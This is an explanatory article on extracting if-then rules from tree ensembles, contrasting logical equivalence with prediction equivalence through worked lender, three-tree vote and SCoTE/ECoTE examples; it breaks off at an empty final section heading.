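# Logical equivalence and prediction equivalence when a learned model is compressed into rules

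## Tree ensembles, rules and why people compress one into the other

Rule extraction rewrites a trained machine-learning model as if-then rules that a person can read. In much of the published work, the original model is a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, sometimes hundreds, by adding them up or taking a vote. A lender might train such an ensemble on past loans and then want a page of rules showing which applicants it turns down. Whoever extracts the rules can require them to agree with the model on every possible input or only on the examples it learned from. That choice affects how many rules there are, how long they take to find and what anyone can conclude from reading them.

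### Trees and their paths

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, which is a row of feature values such as an applicant's income, debt and years in the current job. The root, at the top of the tree, tests one feature, usually by comparing it with a threshold, for example to check whether income is at most 30,000. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which ends the path and holds the prediction. The prediction can be a class, such as "refuse", or a number.

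Since each test has two outcomes, an input follows one path and ends in one leaf. Joining the tests along that path with "and" gives a rule, such as "if income is above 30,000 and debt is at most 10,000, approve." A tree with four leaves is four such rules, and no input satisfies more than one. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives a real example, which predicts household income from answers to the 2022 General Social Survey, using features such as the spouse's years of education. Four sentences can describe the whole tree, but it accounts for only 28% of the variation in income on data held back from training, compared with 55% for an ensemble of 500 trees.

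### Bagging and boosting

Single trees are unstable, meaning that a modest change to the training data can produce a quite different tree. Bagging makes use of this instability. It draws many random samples from the training data, with replacement, grows a tree on each, and averages the trees' numerical predictions or takes a majority vote over their classes. A random forest does the same but limits each test to a random subset of the features.

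Boosting grows its trees in sequence. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced a widely used boosting program, write the prediction for an input x as a plain sum over K trees:

ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here f₁(x) is the score in the leaf that x reaches in tree 1, and so on. Each training step keeps the existing trees fixed and searches for one more tree that best reduces the remaining error, with a penalty for complexity. It then scales down the new tree's scores, which leaves room for later trees to improve on the result. With squared error, each new tree is in effect fitted to the gaps between the current predictions and the true values.

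XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes random forests and boosted trees as "really the same models" that differ in how they are trained. A compression algorithm that starts from a finished ensemble can therefore often handle either, as long as it accounts for whether the trees' outputs are combined by a sum, an average or a vote. Tree ensembles also remain competitive with newer methods. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a large pretrained model for tables on a collection of 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner.

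### Why readable trees make an unreadable model

Liu and colleagues trained an ensemble of 500 trees on the survey. Each tree has a depth of 6 and up to 64 leaves. With one rule per leaf, the ensemble has up to 32,000 rules. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability in a 2001 essay.

Length is only part of the problem. Each rule in an ensemble also contributes just a score, which means little until it is combined with the scores from all the other trees. Two very small trees, with invented numbers and money in thousands, are enough to show this.

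Tree A has three leaves:

- income at most 30: −2
- income above 30 and debt at most 10: +2
- income above 30 and debt above 10: −1

Tree B has two:

- at most 2 years in the job: −0.5
- more than 2 years in the job: +1.5

The lender approves a loan when the sum is above zero. An applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 15 and six years in the job reaches the leaf with −1 in tree A and the leaf with +1.5 in tree B. The sum is +0.5, so the lender approves the loan, although someone who had read only tree A would have expected a refusal. The rule that decides this case is to approve when income is above 30, debt is above 10 and time in the job is more than 2 years. This rule combines a path in A with a path in B and appears in neither tree alone.

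### Multiplying out the paths

Nothing stops us from writing down all such combinations. Three paths in tree A and two in tree B make six.

| Path in tree A | Path in tree B | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| income ≤ 30 | job ≤ 2 years | −2.5 | refuse |
| income ≤ 30 | job > 2 years | −0.5 | refuse |
| income > 30, debt ≤ 10 | job ≤ 2 years | +1.5 | approve |
| income > 30, debt ≤ 10 | job > 2 years | +3.5 | approve |
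| income > 30, debt > 10 | job ≤ 2 years | −1.5 | refuse |
| income > 30, debt > 10 | job > 2 years | +0.5 | approve |

Every applicant fits exactly one row, which gives the ensemble's score. The table matches the two trees exactly over the whole feature space, meaning every combination of feature values, including those no applicant will ever have.

An exact list of stand-alone rules therefore always exists, but its length is the product of the trees' leaf counts. Twenty trees with 8 leaves each have 160 paths in total, which a person could read. Combining one path from each tree gives 8²⁰ rules, or about 10¹⁸, which is far too many to read.

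Ensembles trained on real data also produce very large numbers of combined rules. In *Explainable Models via Compression of Tree Ensembles*, Yan, Natarajan and colleagues (2022) start with an example of two trees that predict whether a professor advises a student. Each tree has five leaves, so combining them gives 25 rules. They then trained boosted ensembles of 20 trees on tasks such as matching citations and predicting co-authors. The smallest ensemble had 80 paths in total, and multiplying the path counts of its trees gives about 10¹² possible combinations. The largest had 259 paths and about 10²² combinations. The combined rules are also long because each includes the conditions of twenty paths, with averages between 16 and 58 conditions depending on the task.

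These products are upper limits, and the number of rules can sometimes be reduced without loss. Some combinations are impossible and can be dropped. For example, if tree B tested for income above 50, no applicant could satisfy both that test and tree A's "income at most 30". Other combinations can be merged. Both rows with income at most 30 end in refusal, so the single rule "income at most 30: refuse" can replace them. The two rows with low debt and higher income can be merged in the same way, which leaves four rules instead of six.

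The merging works only for a reader who needs the decision and not the score. All six sums in the table differ, so a lender who ranks applicants by score would have to keep every row. Published methods differ on whether to preserve the score. Yan and colleagues carry the numerical scores through the compression. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) looks for the smallest single tree that predicts the same class as the ensemble for every input, but the scores need not match.

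### Rule sets and decision lists

The surviving rules can take either of two forms. A rule set has no order. When there are only two classes it is enough to list the rules for one of them and let everything else fall to the other:

- approve if income is above 30 and debt is at most 10
- approve if income is above 30 and the applicant has been in the job more than 2 years

In logical terms this is an "or" of "ands". The two rules overlap, since someone with a good income, little debt and a long-held job satisfies both, but this is harmless because both lead to approval. Overlap becomes a problem when a rule set contains rules for several classes. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) gives an example about whether to go on a date. A good television programme means no, a weekday means no, and a warm weekend means yes. On a warm weekend with good television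 the rules contradict each other, and on a weekend with neither warm weather nor good television no rule applies. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) counts both situations as errors.

A decision list puts the rules in order, and the first one that matches gives the prediction:

1. if income is at most 30, refuse
2. else if debt is at most 10, approve
3. else if the applicant has been in the job more than 2 years, approve
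4. else refuse

The last line of a decision list matches any remaining input, so every input gets exactly one answer. Rivest (1987) introduced decision lists in *Learning Decision Lists* and describes them as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come before the broad patterns.

A decision list can be smaller than a rule set because its rules are read in order. For one set of eight training examples, Yu and colleagues give a smallest possible rule set of size 11, counting each condition and each prediction as one, and a smallest possible decision list of size 7. But a line from a decision list can mislead when quoted alone, because it applies only to cases that the lines above it didn't catch. In a list of two hundred lines, the last few mean very little by themselves. "Debt at most 10: approve" is false as a statement about our lender, because it holds only for applicants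 whom the income test has already let through, and an applicant with an income of 20 and no debt is refused.

### What the compressed version is for

One reason to compress a model is to make it readable. Vidal and colleagues mention medicine, custody decisions and credit as areas where people need to understand a model's possible distortions before relying on it. These readers may be satisfied with a broad picture. Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from their 32,000, and those ten still account for 50% of the variation in household income, against 55% for the full ensemble. The ten rules are a good short model of household income, but they may give a different prediction from the ensemble for any particular household.

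Checking a model is more demanding. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's model ever refuses someone with a high income and no debt. The question includes applicants who don't appear in any record so far. If the rules may differ from the model on such people, finding no such refusal in the rules does not show that the model never makes one.

People also compress models to make them faster. A single tree needs only as many comparisons as it has levels, which Vidal and colleagues think could be useful on devices with little time or processing power. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) start from fraud detection, where an answer has to arrive in under 2 milliseconds. Large pretrained models for tables take 151 milliseconds or more on a graphics processor, so the researchers trained boosted trees to imitate one. The trees answer in 1.9 milliseconds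 on an ordinary processor core. Here the tree ensemble is the result of the compression, not its starting point. A fast copy often only needs to be about as accurate as the original. But if a regulator has already approved the original, the copy's decisions are unapproved wherever the two models disagree.

How closely the rules must match the model therefore depends on their purpose. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, similarly distinguish extracting rules to understand a model's predictions from extracting them to get a new, more understandable predictor. Fidelity, the share of a stated set of inputs on which the rules and the model agree, is the measure for the first purpose, and accuracy on new data is the measure for the second. They add that earlier work on tree ensembles mostly reports accuracy and neglects fidelity,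 which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the rules to explain the ensemble. The strictest requirement is logical equivalence, which means that the rules and the model agree on every input in the feature space. Prediction equivalence requires agreement only on the training examples.

An older approach guarantees neither kind of equivalence. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik used a trained neural network to label its own training examples and newly generated ones, then grew a small decision tree on those labels (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). The method needs only the network's answers, and Craven (1996) notes that it applies equally to "any other learned model". Breiman and Nong Shang did much the same with tree ensembles in 1996. Knowledge distillation, the later and now common version, usually trains the small model on the large one's probabilities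 instead of its class labels, as Tanna and colleagues do. How closely the small model matches the large one depends on training, and the two may disagree on any given input, including one from the training data.

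## The two requirements defined on one small example

Call the original model f and the rules that replace it g. Each takes an input x and returns an answer, for now a class such as "yes" or "no". The definitions use two sets of inputs, X and S. X is the feature space, which *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) defines as the product of the features' domains. A feature's domain is the set of values it can take. S is the set of training inputs, without their labels.

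- Logical equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every x in X.
- Prediction equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every x in S.

Since every training input is also a point in the feature space, logically equivalent rules are always prediction equivalent. The reverse can fail, because rules that match the model throughout S may differ from it elsewhere in X. An input on which the two differ is called a counterexample. Yajima and Matsui (2026) use this term in *PINE*, their work on removing trees from ensembles. A single counterexample anywhere in X refutes logical equivalence, but it refutes prediction equivalence only if it is in S.

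### Three trees and eight inputs

Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. Each of three trees tests a different one and votes yes if its value is yes. The ensemble returns the majority vote. In the training data, A always equals B, and all four combinations that fit this pattern occur.

| A | B | C | Yes votes | Model | Training data | "If A then yes" | "If B then yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
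| no | no | no | 0 | no | seen | no | no |
| no | no | yes | 1 | no | seen | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | yes | seen | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes | seen | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | 1 | no | unseen | yes (wrong) | no |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | yes | unseen | no (wrong) | yes |
| no | yes | no | 1 | no | unseen | no | yes (wrong) |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | yes | unseen | yes | no (wrong) |

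Multiplying out the trees' paths gives these eight rows, four of which end in yes. The two rows where A and B are both yes differ only in C, so "A and B" covers both. Merging the others in the same way gives the exact rules:

- yes if A and B
- yes if A and C
- yes if B and C

The answer for every other input is no. No exact set has fewer "yes" rules, because each of the three inputs with exactly two yes votes needs its own rule. A rule that covered two of them could test only the feature they share. For example, a rule that covers both "A and B only" and "A and C only" can test only A, so it also covers "A only", where the model's answer is no.

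Prediction equivalence is a much weaker requirement because it covers only the training data. The single rule "If A then yes" matches the ensemble on all four rows marked as seen, so it is prediction equivalent to the ensemble. It gives a different answer on two of the eight possible inputs, the one where only A is yes and the one where only B and C are yes. Its fidelity is 100% on the training inputs and 75% on the whole feature space.

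"If B then yes" has the same two percentages, but it fails on the other two unseen inputs. The two rules contradict each other on every input where A and B differ. On those inputs the votes for A and B cancel out and C determines the model's output, yet neither rule mentions C. This omission matters a good deal if someone offers either rule as an explanation of the model. Under the definition, neither rule is better than the other. An algorithm that drops conditions one at a time could return either, depending on which condition it tries first.

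These are only two of the 16 functions that match the model on the training data, since each of the four unseen inputs can have either answer (2⁴ = 16). The model itself is one of the 16. The number of matching functions grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes/no features have 1,048,576 combinations, and a training set with 50,000 distinct rows leaves 998,576 of them unseen.

With numerical features the feature space is infinite, but a tree ensemble's answer changes only at the thresholds in its trees. Vidal and colleagues use the term "cells" for the boxes between neighbouring thresholds, within which the answer is constant. The two-tree lender described earlier has one threshold each for income, debt and time in the job, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Logical equivalence for that lender means matching the ensemble throughout all eight. Prediction equivalence allows the thresholds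 to differ. If no past applicant had an income between 30 and 34, a rule with "income above 33" fits the records as well as one with "income above 30", but the two rules can give different answers for a new applicant with an income of 32.

### Don't-care inputs

Designers of logic circuits have a precise way to describe this freedom. Take the circuit that shows a digit on a display with seven bars. Four wires, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, carry the digit. They could carry any number from 0 to 15, but a digit is never above 9, so the last six combinations don't arrive. The bar at the lower left lights up for 0, 2, 6 and 8. If it must also stay dark for 10 to 15, the shortest rules are:

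- light if wire 2 is on and wires 1 and 8 are off
- light if wires 1, 2 and 4 are off

If the bar may do anything for 10 to 15, each rule loses a condition:

- light if wire 2 is on and wire 1 is off
- light if wires 1 and 4 are off

The shorter rules would light the bar for a 10, which does no harm as long as the circuit never receives a 10. The circuit may output anything for the combinations from 10 to 15, which are called don't-care inputs.

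*SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (2007) provides definitions that make prediction equivalence formal. An incompletely specified function has a fixed output, 0 or 1, on some inputs and a don't-care on at least one other. A complete function is compatible with it if the two agree on every input with a fixed output. If the model's answers on the training inputs are the fixed outputs and all other inputs are don't-cares, the prediction-equivalent rules are exactly the compatible ones. For the three trees, two inputs are fixed at yes, two are fixed at no and four are don't-cares.

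Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram applied the idea to neural networks in *NullaNet* (2018). They trained networks whose inner units have only two possible outputs, then recorded each unit's output for the input combinations that the training samples produce and treated all other combinations as don't-cares. Each unit's record therefore grows in proportion to the training set rather than exponentially with the number of inputs to the unit. The minimiser typically fills in a don't-care with the answer of nearby recorded inputs, which they consider particularly useful for inputs that did not come up in training. This makes sense when similar inputs tend to have similar answers, but it gives no guidance for the three trees, because every unseen input there is one change away from a seen yes and one change away from a seen no.

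*ReducedLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues, 2024) compresses networks made of lookup tables. It treats the requirement as a constraint and minimises the circuit's area, provided the new function matches the old one on every training input. On a small network that classifies particle jets, an existing lossless method had cut the number of hardware tables from 4,387 to 3,299. Treating unobserved table entries as don't-cares cut it to 2,895, and test accuracy stayed at 72.525%. Even filling those entries with random values lowered accuracy only to 72.494%.

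This suggests that the free entries seldom affect the result on new data from the same source. It is weaker evidence that the networks agree, because two networks can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different inputs. The method also uses less freedom than prediction equivalence allows, because it marks don't-cares in each small table separately. An input that is new to the network as a whole may still produce only familiar combinations inside it, in which case the network's answer stays the same.

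*Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution* (2020) distinguishes external don't-cares, where the output does not matter, from satisfiability don't-cares, where a combination of values can never appear. For instance, if an "and" gate and an "or" gate share their input wires, the "and" can't be on while the "or" is off. Unlike the don't-cares in the digit display, an input that is merely missing from the training data fits neither description, because nobody has decided that the model's answer to it is unimportant or shown that it can't occur.

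In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) convert language models into logic circuits, using tables of the combinations observed in a sample. They classify every other combination as a satisfiability don't-care and merge yes/no features that are equal on all the data, as one might merge A and B here. But a sample can only show that a combination did not appear, not that it could not appear.

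### Model outputs or true labels

In both definitions, f(x) is the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the model wrongly answers yes when A and B are yes and C is no, but is right on the other three training inputs. "If A then yes" repeats this mistake and remains prediction equivalent. "If A and C then yes" is correct on all four training inputs, but it is not prediction equivalent because it answers no on the input where the model wrongly answers yes.

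*Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for an example's label and the class the ensemble gives it, and requires the smaller ensemble to match the class given by the original ensemble. *On Learning with LAD* (2023) uses the labels instead. It concerns logical analysis of data, a method that learns rules directly from examples. The method also starts from a function with fixed values on the training inputs and looks for a complete function that agrees with them, called an extension. The mathematics is the same as for don't-cares, but the fixed values are the examples' labels, and there is no model to compress.

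Li and colleagues combine the two by fitting their circuit only on the training tweets that the original network classifies correctly, where label and output coincide. For one network, a version of BERT, this excludes about 17% of the training tweets. They reason that a small circuit can make only a few distinctions and should not use them to copy errors. Excluding the errors is sensible if the circuit is to replace the network, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit, which is to find them.

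When a model fits its training labels perfectly, matching its outputs on S is the same as matching the labels. Any rules that fit the training labels are then prediction equivalent to the model, even rules written by someone who never saw it. Two models that both fit the labels perfectly have the same prediction-equivalent rules, even if the models are very different. In this case, the requirement reflects nothing about the model except that it fits its training data.

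### Class or score

As with the lender's table, fewer rows can merge when the rules must reproduce the score than when they must reproduce only the class. In the three-tree example, the score is the number of yes votes. Changing any one answer changes the score by one, so no rows can merge, and stand-alone rules that reproduce the score on every input must number at least eight. The training inputs have four different scores, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so reproducing the score on those inputs alone takes four rules, which have to test C. "If A then yes" matches the class on the training data but not the score.

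Class-level equivalence also allows changes to the ensemble that don't affect its decisions. If the three trees' votes have weights of 3, 2 and 2 instead of 1, 1 and 1, the scores differ, but any two trees still outweigh the third, so all eight decisions stay the same. Emine and colleagues use this freedom to remove trees and choose new weights for the rest, while keeping the highest-scoring class the same for every possible input. On a dataset about rearrests, their method reduced ensembles of 50 trees to 13 on average without changing any predicted class. When two classes have equal scores, the predicted class also depends on how the model breaks ties, so the tie-breaking rule is part of f.

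Class-level rules hold only for the cut-off used when they were extracted. If the three trees' cut-off later changes from a majority to a unanimous vote, rules that were exact for the majority give the wrong class on three of the eight inputs. Rules that preserve the scores, such as those Yan and colleagues extract, would still work with the new cut-off.

### Same function, different computation

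Equivalence concerns only inputs and outputs, so two equivalent models can differ in other ways. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) compare two trees for the function "A and B", one that tests A first and one that tests B first. The trees give the same answer on every complete input. But if A is missing and B is no, the first tree can't be followed past its root, even though the answer must be no whatever A is. A common measure of feature importance also rates one feature twice as high as the other, and which feature rates higher depends on the tree.

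This kind of duplication is widespread. McTavish and colleagues collected all trees with at most three levels whose training objective, a combination of errors and size, was close to the best possible. On the rearrest data, they found 12,785 trees on average, but only 2,135 different functions. On data about whether people accept a coupon, they found 666 trees and 55 functions.

They call such trees predictively equivalent, meaning that the trees agree on all inputs, which is logical equivalence. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define the phrase the same way and note that it applies to any two models, such as a single tree and a random forest. Yajima and Matsui use the almost identical term "prediction equivalence" both for agreement on the entire input space and for agreement on a region of plausible inputs. Readers therefore have to check which inputs each use of these terms covers.

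| Work | Term | Agreement required on | Output that must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | logic-equivalent | all inputs | score |
| Yan and colleagues | data-equivalent | training examples | score |
| Vidal and colleagues | faithful | all inputs | class |
| Emine and colleagues | functionally identical, faithful | all inputs | class |
| McTavish and colleagues | predictively equivalent | all inputs | class |
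| Marques-Silva and Ignatiev | predictive equivalent | all inputs | class |
| Yajima and Matsui | prediction equivalence | all inputs, or a stated region | class |

Two rule sets can also look different and still compute the same function. For the function "yes if the three answers are not all the same", one shortest rule set is "A and not B", "B and not C", "C and not A". Another is "A and not C", "B and not A", "C and not B". Both are correct on all eight inputs, and they have no rule in common.

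This affects the test that McTavish and colleagues use, which reduces each tree to a shortest "or" of "ands" and compares the results. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that the test is reliable only if the program always picks the same one of several equally short forms, which they consider hard to guarantee in practice. Otherwise the test may report two equivalent trees as different, though it never reports two different trees as equivalent. They replace it with a method that compares two single trees directly, without minimising them first, in time polynomial in their size.

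Lossless compression of the model file guarantees more than logical equivalence, because decoding the file restores the original trees exactly, including their scores and the order of their tests. Painsky and Rosset (2018), in *Lossless (and Lossy) Compression of Random Forests*, start from a forest of 1,000 trees that takes up 733.7 megabytes even after standard compression. Their format stores each tree's shape as a string of ones for tests and zeros for leaves, then encodes the tests and leaf values so that common ones take fewer bits. A person who decodes the file still has as many trees to read as before. Exact rules can be much shorter because they leave out information needed to recover the forest. For example, the rules "A and B, A and C, B and C" could come from trees whose votes had weights of 1, 1 and 1 or 3, 2 and 2.

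### When A equals B by law

Logical equivalence can seem too strict when some inputs are impossible. Suppose A records whether an applicant is at least 18, and B records whether the applicant was born at least 18 years ago. A and B then always have the same value, so the four unseen rows of the table describe people who can't exist. Rejecting "if A then yes" because of those rows would be pedantic.

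A third definition deals with this case. Let K be a set of background facts about the inputs, such as A = B. The rules g are equivalent to f given K if g(x) = f(x) for every x in X that satisfies K. Given A = B, "if A then yes" and "if B then yes" are both equivalent to the three trees. If A instead records whether someone has a mortgage and B whether they are married, and the two happened to match in a small sample, the rule, the model and the training data are all unchanged. But A = B is then not a fact about applicants, so the equivalence fails.

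Equivalence given background facts K includes the other two definitions as special cases. With no background facts, it is logical equivalence. If K is the statement "x is one of the training inputs", it is prediction equivalence, but no one expects that statement to hold for the inputs the model will receive in use. Rules that are equivalent given K are guaranteed to match the model only on inputs for which K is true. Some algorithms accept background facts, or an estimate of which combinations of feature values are plausible, as input.

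Some facts follow from how the features were made. McTavish and colleagues split numerical features into yes/no questions, so if "age below 5" is yes, "age below 8" must be too. Other facts may hold only in the training data. In an example from Yan and colleagues, every professor in the training data has a publication, so the version of their algorithm that relies on training examples drops the condition "has a publication" from a rule that already requires a professor. A newly appointed professor with no recorded publications would satisfy the shortened rule but not the original, and could get a different score from the ensemble.

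More data from the same source can make exceptions look rare, but it can't show that they are impossible. If A equals B in 1,000 randomly drawn examples, exceptions could still make up about 0.3% of cases. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain no exceptions about one time in twenty. Calling A = B a law requires knowing how the features are defined or which entries the form rejects.

A law that is true of people may not hold in the records about them, because of a typing error or a faulty sensor. Similarly, combinations that circuit designers assume can't happen sometimes occur at power-up or after electrical interference, and some circuits raise an alarm when one does. A program that runs "if A then yes" can also check that A equals B and pass the case to a person when they differ.

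## One algorithm run under both requirements: SCoTE and ECoTE

Yan and colleagues state both requirements and build a version of the same algorithm for each. SCoTE produces rules that are logically equivalent to the tree ensemble, while ECoTE preserves only the ensemble's scores on the training examples. Both versions turn each tree into a decision list, merge the lists one at a time and shorten the result as they go. They differ only in the test for what they may remove, so running both on the same ensemble shows fairly directly how much the stricter requirement limits the shortening.

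### Trees over linked records

The lender's trees tested the columns of one table. The trees here are relational, which means that the data consist of linked records, and a test can ask whether a suitable record exists. In the adviser example, the ensemble scores the claim that person a is advised by person b, using records of publications, courses and teaching assistants. Its first tree amounts to this decision list, where w1 to w5 stand for the scores in the leaves:

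1. b is a professor, and a and b share a publication: w1
2. b is a professor, and a has a publication: w2
3. b is a professor, and a has been in the programme for six years: w3
4. b is a professor: w4
5. anything else: w5

The second tree becomes another list of five:

1. b taught a course for which a was the teaching assistant: w6
2. b taught a course: w7
3. a and b share a publication: w8
4. b has a publication: w9
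5. anything else: w10

Every condition in these lists is positive, although the paths in the trees also contain negative ones. The full path to w2 requires that b is a professor, that a has a publication, and that a and b have no publication together. The negative condition covers all of a's papers, so if a wrote one paper with b and another alone, the tree still sends the pair to w1. TILDE, the program that learns these trees, does not let later tests on the "no" branch refer to the shared paper. Blockeel, De Raedt and colleagues explain in *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning From Interpretations* (2000) that this branch matters only when no such paper exists.

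Dropping the negative conditions is safe because the list always places a tree's "yes" branch before its "no" branch. If line 2 is the first match for a pair, a and b can't share a publication, because line 1 would have matched already. The missing negative condition therefore holds. Conversely, a pair that the tree sends to w2 satisfies the positive conditions of line 2 and can't match line 1, because line 1 requires a shared publication and the pair has none. The same argument works for every leaf, so the list and the tree give the same score for every possible pair. Blockeel and colleagues convert TILDE's trees into Prolog programs in the same way. Each rule ends in a "cut", a command that stops the search at the first match, and *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) calls the cut essential for ensuring that only one branch applies.

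### Merging two lists

The algorithm merges the two lists by pairing each rule in one with each rule in the other, as with the lender's two trees, and adding their scores (or averaging them for bagged trees). It also renames the variables, so that "a publication" in one list need not be the same publication as in the other. Of the 25 combined rules, the first gives a score of w1 + w6 to a professor and a student who share a publication and worked on a course together. The last has no conditions and gives a score of w5 + w10.

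The combined rules are in dictionary order, with the rules that use line 1 of the first list at the top, then those that use line 2, and so on. Suppose a pair's first match is line 2 in the first list and line 4 in the second. The combined rule w2 + w9 matches it. Any combined rule higher up contains either line 1 of the first list or one of lines 1 to 3 of the second, and the pair matches none of those lines. So w2 + w9 is the first match in the merged list, and the score is the sum of the two trees' outputs.

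Yan and colleagues prove that other orders work too, as long as they preserve the order within each original list. A pair that satisfies both "line 1 with line 2" and "line 2 with line 1" also satisfies "line 1 with line 1", which is above both, so the order of those two doesn't matter.

The merged list then replaces the first list, and the algorithm merges it with the third tree. Shortening the list after every merge avoids writing out all the combinations of 20 trees and keeps the list manageable if it removes enough.

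### What SCoTE removes

SCoTE relies on subsumption. One rule subsumes another if its variables can be renamed so that all of its conditions appear among the other rule's conditions. For example, the rule "b is a professor, and a and b share a publication" subsumes the same rule with "and b taught a course" added. Any pair that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one.

This lets SCoTE shorten individual rules. The combined rule w1 + w8 requires that b is a professor and that a and b share a publication, and the second tree repeats the publication condition. Because of the renaming, the two conditions could refer to different publications, but one publication is enough to satisfy both, so SCoTE drops the repeated condition.

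It also lets SCoTE delete whole rules. The rule w1 + w9 requires a shared publication and a publication by b. Every pair that satisfies it also satisfies the shortened w1 + w8 just above, so no pair reaches w1 + w9. The same is true of w1 + w10, so three of the five rules that begin with w1 remain.

Applying both checks to all 25 rules leaves 20. The other three deleted rules, w2 + w8, w3 + w8 and w4 + w8, contradict themselves. In each, the conditions from the first tree require that professor b shares no publication with a, while those from the second tree require that they share one. The rule w5 + w8 stays because w5 covers people who are not professors, and they may still have written a paper with a.

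Testing subsumption is NP-complete, so it can be very slow for long rules. The algorithm therefore splits each rule into groups of conditions, so that different groups share no variables except a and b. "a and b share a publication" is one group, since both of its conditions refer to the same paper, and "b is a professor" is another. The adviser example has only seven different groups. SCoTE compares the groups with each other once, stores the results in a table, and looks them up whenever it compares combined rules.

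### Why the exact list may not be the shortest

SCoTE only deletes. It never writes a new rule, and this can leave the list longer than necessary. In the three-tree vote from the previous section, each tree contributes the list "feature is yes: 1, else: 0". Merging the three gives eight rules, one for each combination of A, B and C. None of the eight subsumes a rule below it, so SCoTE keeps them all. But six rules are enough to give the exact number of yes votes on every input:

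1. A, B and C are all yes: 3
2. A is yes, B and C are no: 1
3. A is yes: 2
4. B and C are yes: 2
5. B and C are no: 0
6. anything else: 1

Lines 3 and 6 each cover two inputs because the lines above them already handle the exceptions. This list needs negative conditions, which SCoTE's format doesn't allow. A list with only positive conditions needs at least eight lines.

Subsumption also compares conditions as they are written and uses no background facts. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) gives an example rule that requires a salary above zero and an age above 10. If only people aged 18 or over can have a salary, the age condition is redundant, but comparing the two conditions as symbols would not reveal that. Whole redundant rules can remain for the same reason. Suppose a feature has exactly three possible values and a list has a rule for each. A default rule below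 them can never apply, but none of the three subsumes it because only all three together cover every case.

Subsumption also doesn't use the scores. SCoTE keeps two neighbouring rules with the same score if each matches inputs that the rules above it miss, even though such rules could sometimes be merged into one. SCoTE's output is exact, but a shorter exact list may exist.

### What ECoTE removes

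ECoTE replaces subsumption with a check against the training data. It goes through the combined rules from the top and, for each rule, finds the training examples that satisfy it but no earlier rule. If there are none, it deletes the rule. Otherwise it tries removing groups of conditions and accepts a removal if it leaves this set of examples unchanged. Every training example therefore keeps its score through each merge.

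In the three-tree vote, A always equals B in the training data. Merging the lists for A and B gives "A and B: 2", "A: 1", "B: 1" and "else: 0". The first rule catches the same examples without B, so ECoTE can shorten it to "A: 2". (If it tried removing A first, it would get "B: 2".) The next two rules catch no remaining examples, and ECoTE deletes them. Merging with the list for C then gives the final result:

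1. A and C: 3
2. A: 2
3. C: 1
4. else: 0

These four rules give the right score on all four training inputs and the wrong score on the other four. With a majority cut-off, two of the wrong scores also change the class, on the same two inputs where "If A then yes" fails.

The list has four rules, the most that ECoTE can produce from four training examples. ECoTE keeps a rule only if it is the first match for at least one training example, and each example has only one first match, so a list built from N examples has at most N rules. This limit, which SCoTE lacks, holds after every merge, so merging in a tree with 5 leaves never produces more than 5N combined rules to check.

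ECoTE also determines the score of inputs unlike anything in the training data. The last rule it keeps matches all the remaining training examples, so ECoTE can remove all of that rule's conditions without changing which of these examples it matches. The rule then becomes the default, and a new input that matches no other rule gets the score of that last group of examples, even if the ensemble would have scored it quite differently.

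### A new professor with no publications

ECoTE drops the condition "b has a publication" from the rule w2 + w9 because every professor in the training data has one. The rule then requires only that b is a professor and that a has a publication. The next rule, w2 + w10, has the same two conditions, so ECoTE deletes it as redundant.

Suppose a new professor b has no publications and has taught no courses, and student a has written one paper without b. The first tree gives this pair w2. In the second tree, the pair fails the tests for courses, shared publications and publications by b, and ends at w10. The ensemble's score is w2 + w10.

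SCoTE's list gives the same result. The pair fails every rule that requires a shared publication or a course, then fails w2 + w9 because the professor has no publication, and matches w2 + w10. In ECoTE's list, the pair instead matches the shortened w2 + w9, assuming the rules above it have kept their conditions about courses and shared publications. Whether they have depends on the rest of the data. The two lists' scores for the pair differ by w9 − w10.

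Yan and colleagues leave the leaf scores as symbols, so the values used here are invented. If w2 is 0.5, w9 is 0.6 and w10 is −0.9, the ensemble and SCoTE give −0.4 and ECoTE gives 1.1. With a cut-off at zero, ECoTE predicts that the professor advises the student, and the ensemble predicts that the professor does not.

The error can remain when the student changes. If a has no publications, the ensemble gives w4 + w10, or w3 + w10 for a student six years into the programme. ECoTE drops the same condition from the corresponding rules with w9, provided that those rules cover some training examples. The error is then again w9 − w10, because ECoTE scores the new professor as one who has published.

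The ensemble's own score may not be a better prediction. Every professor in the data has a publication, so TILDE must have set w10 using only people who are not professors. Yan and colleagues argue that predictions unsupported by any training example are untrustworthy. But ECoTE's list will give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know what the ensemble does with new professors.

### Rule counts in the experiments

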